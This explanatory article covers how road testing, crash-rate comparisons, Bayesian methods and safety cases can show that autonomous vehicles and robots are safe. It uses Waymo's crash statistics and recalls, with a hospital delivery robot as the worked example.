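Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, examined in 2016 whether test driving could show that such cars are safe. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a developer who wants to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse needs

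3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost equal to the total in the test Kalra and Paddock described, but Waymo's record differs from that test. Its miles come from many software releases and from five urban areas, whereas the national death rate also includes country roads. Waymo advises against using national benchmarks because crash rates vary so much from place to place. It doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a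 statistically significant result.

There were 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, about 70 times the rate of deaths, so a fleet can produce useful evidence about injuries much sooner than about deaths.

### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

Waymo counts all crashes of a given severity that involve its driverless cars, whoever was at fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, where Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied it to 56.7 million miles. The results to June 2026 are these:

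| Outcome | Waymo (crashes per million miles) | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true expected number could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be 85 percent below the human figure. In the second row, Waymo raised the human rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the difference would be about 74 percent.

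*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The results ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, with 35 percent fewer in San Francisco. The Austin figure means little because Waymo's cars drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance.

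The institute could not calculate crash rates for other companies, because those companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. Its researchers also had to judge from written reports which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and they kept only 22 percent of the 736 crashes. *Rise of the machines*, the full study, calls this method unsustainable as the fleets grow.

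Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports some critics' argument that the figures mostly demonstrate the value of automatic emergency braking, because the average human-driven fleet used for comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers this objection by comparing Waymo with human drivers in newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers.

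Empty cars are another possible source of bias, because they have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. The empty miles probably lower the injury rate somewhat, but airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and the airbag figures show a similar reduction.

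An overall rate can also hide who bears the risk. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, points out that risk can shift from one group of people to another or concentrate in particular situations. Waymo's figures show 93 percent fewer injury crashes for pedestrians and 86 percent fewer for cyclists, so they show no such shift between those groups. They cannot rule out a concentration of risk in situations the cars rarely meet.

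### School buses and closed freeways

Waymo's cars are supposed to wait when a school bus's red lights are flashing. They also have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the lights were still flashing.

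According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the cars already had the priority features, but the fault appeared only with this release. Similarly, changing one module in a behaviour-based robot can alter which of two unchanged behaviours takes control.

The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 citations related to the fault. No car hit anyone, so the crash comparison would not have revealed the fault however many miles the cars had driven.

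Incidents continued after the correction. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five happened after Waymo reassured the district about its updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those cars may not yet have received the new software, but that cannot explain incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the January incidents and has not yet determined their cause.

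Cars can also fail in an unfamiliar situation even when their software hasn't changed. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after severe weather in San Antonio, because the software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo's published record at the time covered 170 million miles.

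Waymo's cars had a longer series of failures on freeways. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April 2026 when cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

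On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction zone. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles of driving were poor evidence about freeway closures, because its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

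### Combining miles from different versions

Most of Waymo's safety research combines all driverless miles, whatever software the cars were running. The company explains that dividing them by software version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that recent miles count for more because the fleet has grown. This is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but a guarantee concerns the version the cars will run in future.

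Suppose release 3.1 of the delivery robot's software completes 2,900 deliveries without a failure, and release 3.2 then completes 95 without a failure. If the two releases are equally reliable, the combined 2,995 deliveries are enough to claim a success rate of 99.9 percent. The 95 deliveries by release 3.2 alone support a claim of only 96.9 percent. If release 3.2 fails on average once in 50 deliveries, it still has a 15 percent chance of completing 95 without a failure, and the decline would not show in the combined record.

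To combine the two records, engineers need evidence that the releases are alike in ways that affect the result. Replaying old recordings can provide that evidence when few commands differ. A short list of altered files is weaker evidence, as the school-bus fault shows. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that a model of how reliability changes between versions might justify using older results. It says this is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because engineers cannot explain well enough how those components work.

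### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a robot before they test it. In Bayesian inference, they express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But they can rarely justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces few or no failures, the updated distribution depends heavily on the prior they chose.

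*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example "80 percent confident that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand". Infinitely many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

For a record without failures, one can work out this worst case directly. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be a higher failure rate that the hospital would still accept. The least favourable distribution places the belief θ exactly at ε, where a good robot is least likely to produce a clean record. It places the rest just above p, where an unacceptable robot is most likely to produce one. After n clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is at most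 p is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.8, ε = 0.001 and p = 0.01, the confidence starts at 80 percent, reaches 91 percent after 100 clean deliveries and passes 95 percent after 173. Other starting beliefs give different requirements for the same 99 percent success rate:

| Belief before testing | Clean deliveries needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% confident of at most 1 failure in 1,000 | 83 |
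| 80% confident of at most 1 failure in 1,000 | 173 |
| 50% confident of at most 1 failure in 1,000 | 326 |
| 80% confident of at most 1 failure in 200 | 310 |
| None (zero-failure rule) | 299 |

A strong belief saves many runs, but with a weak one the assessor can need more runs than under the zero-failure rule. The zero-failure rule limits how often an unacceptable robot would pass the test, whereas the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about this particular robot. If the assessor believes only that the robot meets the target, so that ε equals p, the formula gives θ however many clean runs follow. The assessor therefore needs a reason to expect the robot to be better than the hospital requires, perhaps a proof or trials of its parts, but an overconfident assessor will stop testing too soon.

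Driverless cars crash, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a more general formula that allows for failures. The assessor must also state the lowest credible failure rate. Otherwise the worst-case distribution could place all the favourable belief on a perfect robot, which a single failure rules out.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to runs that may affect one another. Their model includes the probability that one failure immediately follows another. Suppose the delivery robot fails in 1 percent of trips overall, but half of its failures are followed by another on the next trip because nobody cleans a dirty sensor. Because its failures cluster, the robot has a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trips without a failure, compared with 5 percent if trips were independent.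 The hospital would need about 590 trips without a failure to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how researchers have used such methods for cars whose software changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply evidence about the old version to the new one by assuming that the new version is an improvement. If engineers are 95 percent confident that the old release met its target and 90 percent confident that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85 percent confident that the new one meets the target, before it has driven at all. The 90 percent figure is hard to justify, because an update can have side effects like the school-bus fault.

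Another approach, confidence bootstrapping, expands the service in stages. The developer first allows only as much driving as the evidence supports, and each period of safe driving then adds evidence to support a longer one.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence and states the argument's assumptions. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires one, and the University of York's SACE guidance describes how to build one for an autonomous system in a complex environment. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and uses crash records afterwards to check that process.

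A safety case lets engineers use each kind of evidence for the claim it can support. For the delivery robot, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence before use | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it touches a stationary person | Proof for the runtime guard, brake measurements | Deceleration at every stop |
| Its sensors detect people and objects in time | Trials in the hospital's corridors | Contacts and late detections |
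| At least 99% of parcels arrive within ten minutes | 299 clean deliveries drawn from the porters' log | Late and failed deliveries |
| The robot runs the version that engineers tested | Release records | Software version on every trip |

UL 4600 calls the measurements in the last column safety performance indicators. They are meant to show when a claim or an assumption has become false, preferably before anyone is hurt. If heavier parcels reduce the robot's deceleration below the value in the proof, the hospital can see this at the first hard stop and lower the speed limit that day.

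Some indicators need a threshold, because even a good robot occasionally fails. If the delivery robot's true success rate is 99 percent, it has a 1.8 percent chance of four or more failures in 100 trips, and that chance rises to 74 percent if the success rate drops to 95 percent. An alarm set at four failures would therefore usually detect the decline within two days, though it would occasionally give a false alarm.

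Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault in a similar way, by investigating a rise in the number of cars that passed buses with their stop arms out. The safety case also has to specify what happens after an alarm. The operator might withdraw the robot, restore the previous software or restrict the operating conditions, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway driving in May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state will now let the driverless cars return to freeways there only after Waymo has shown that its corrections work.
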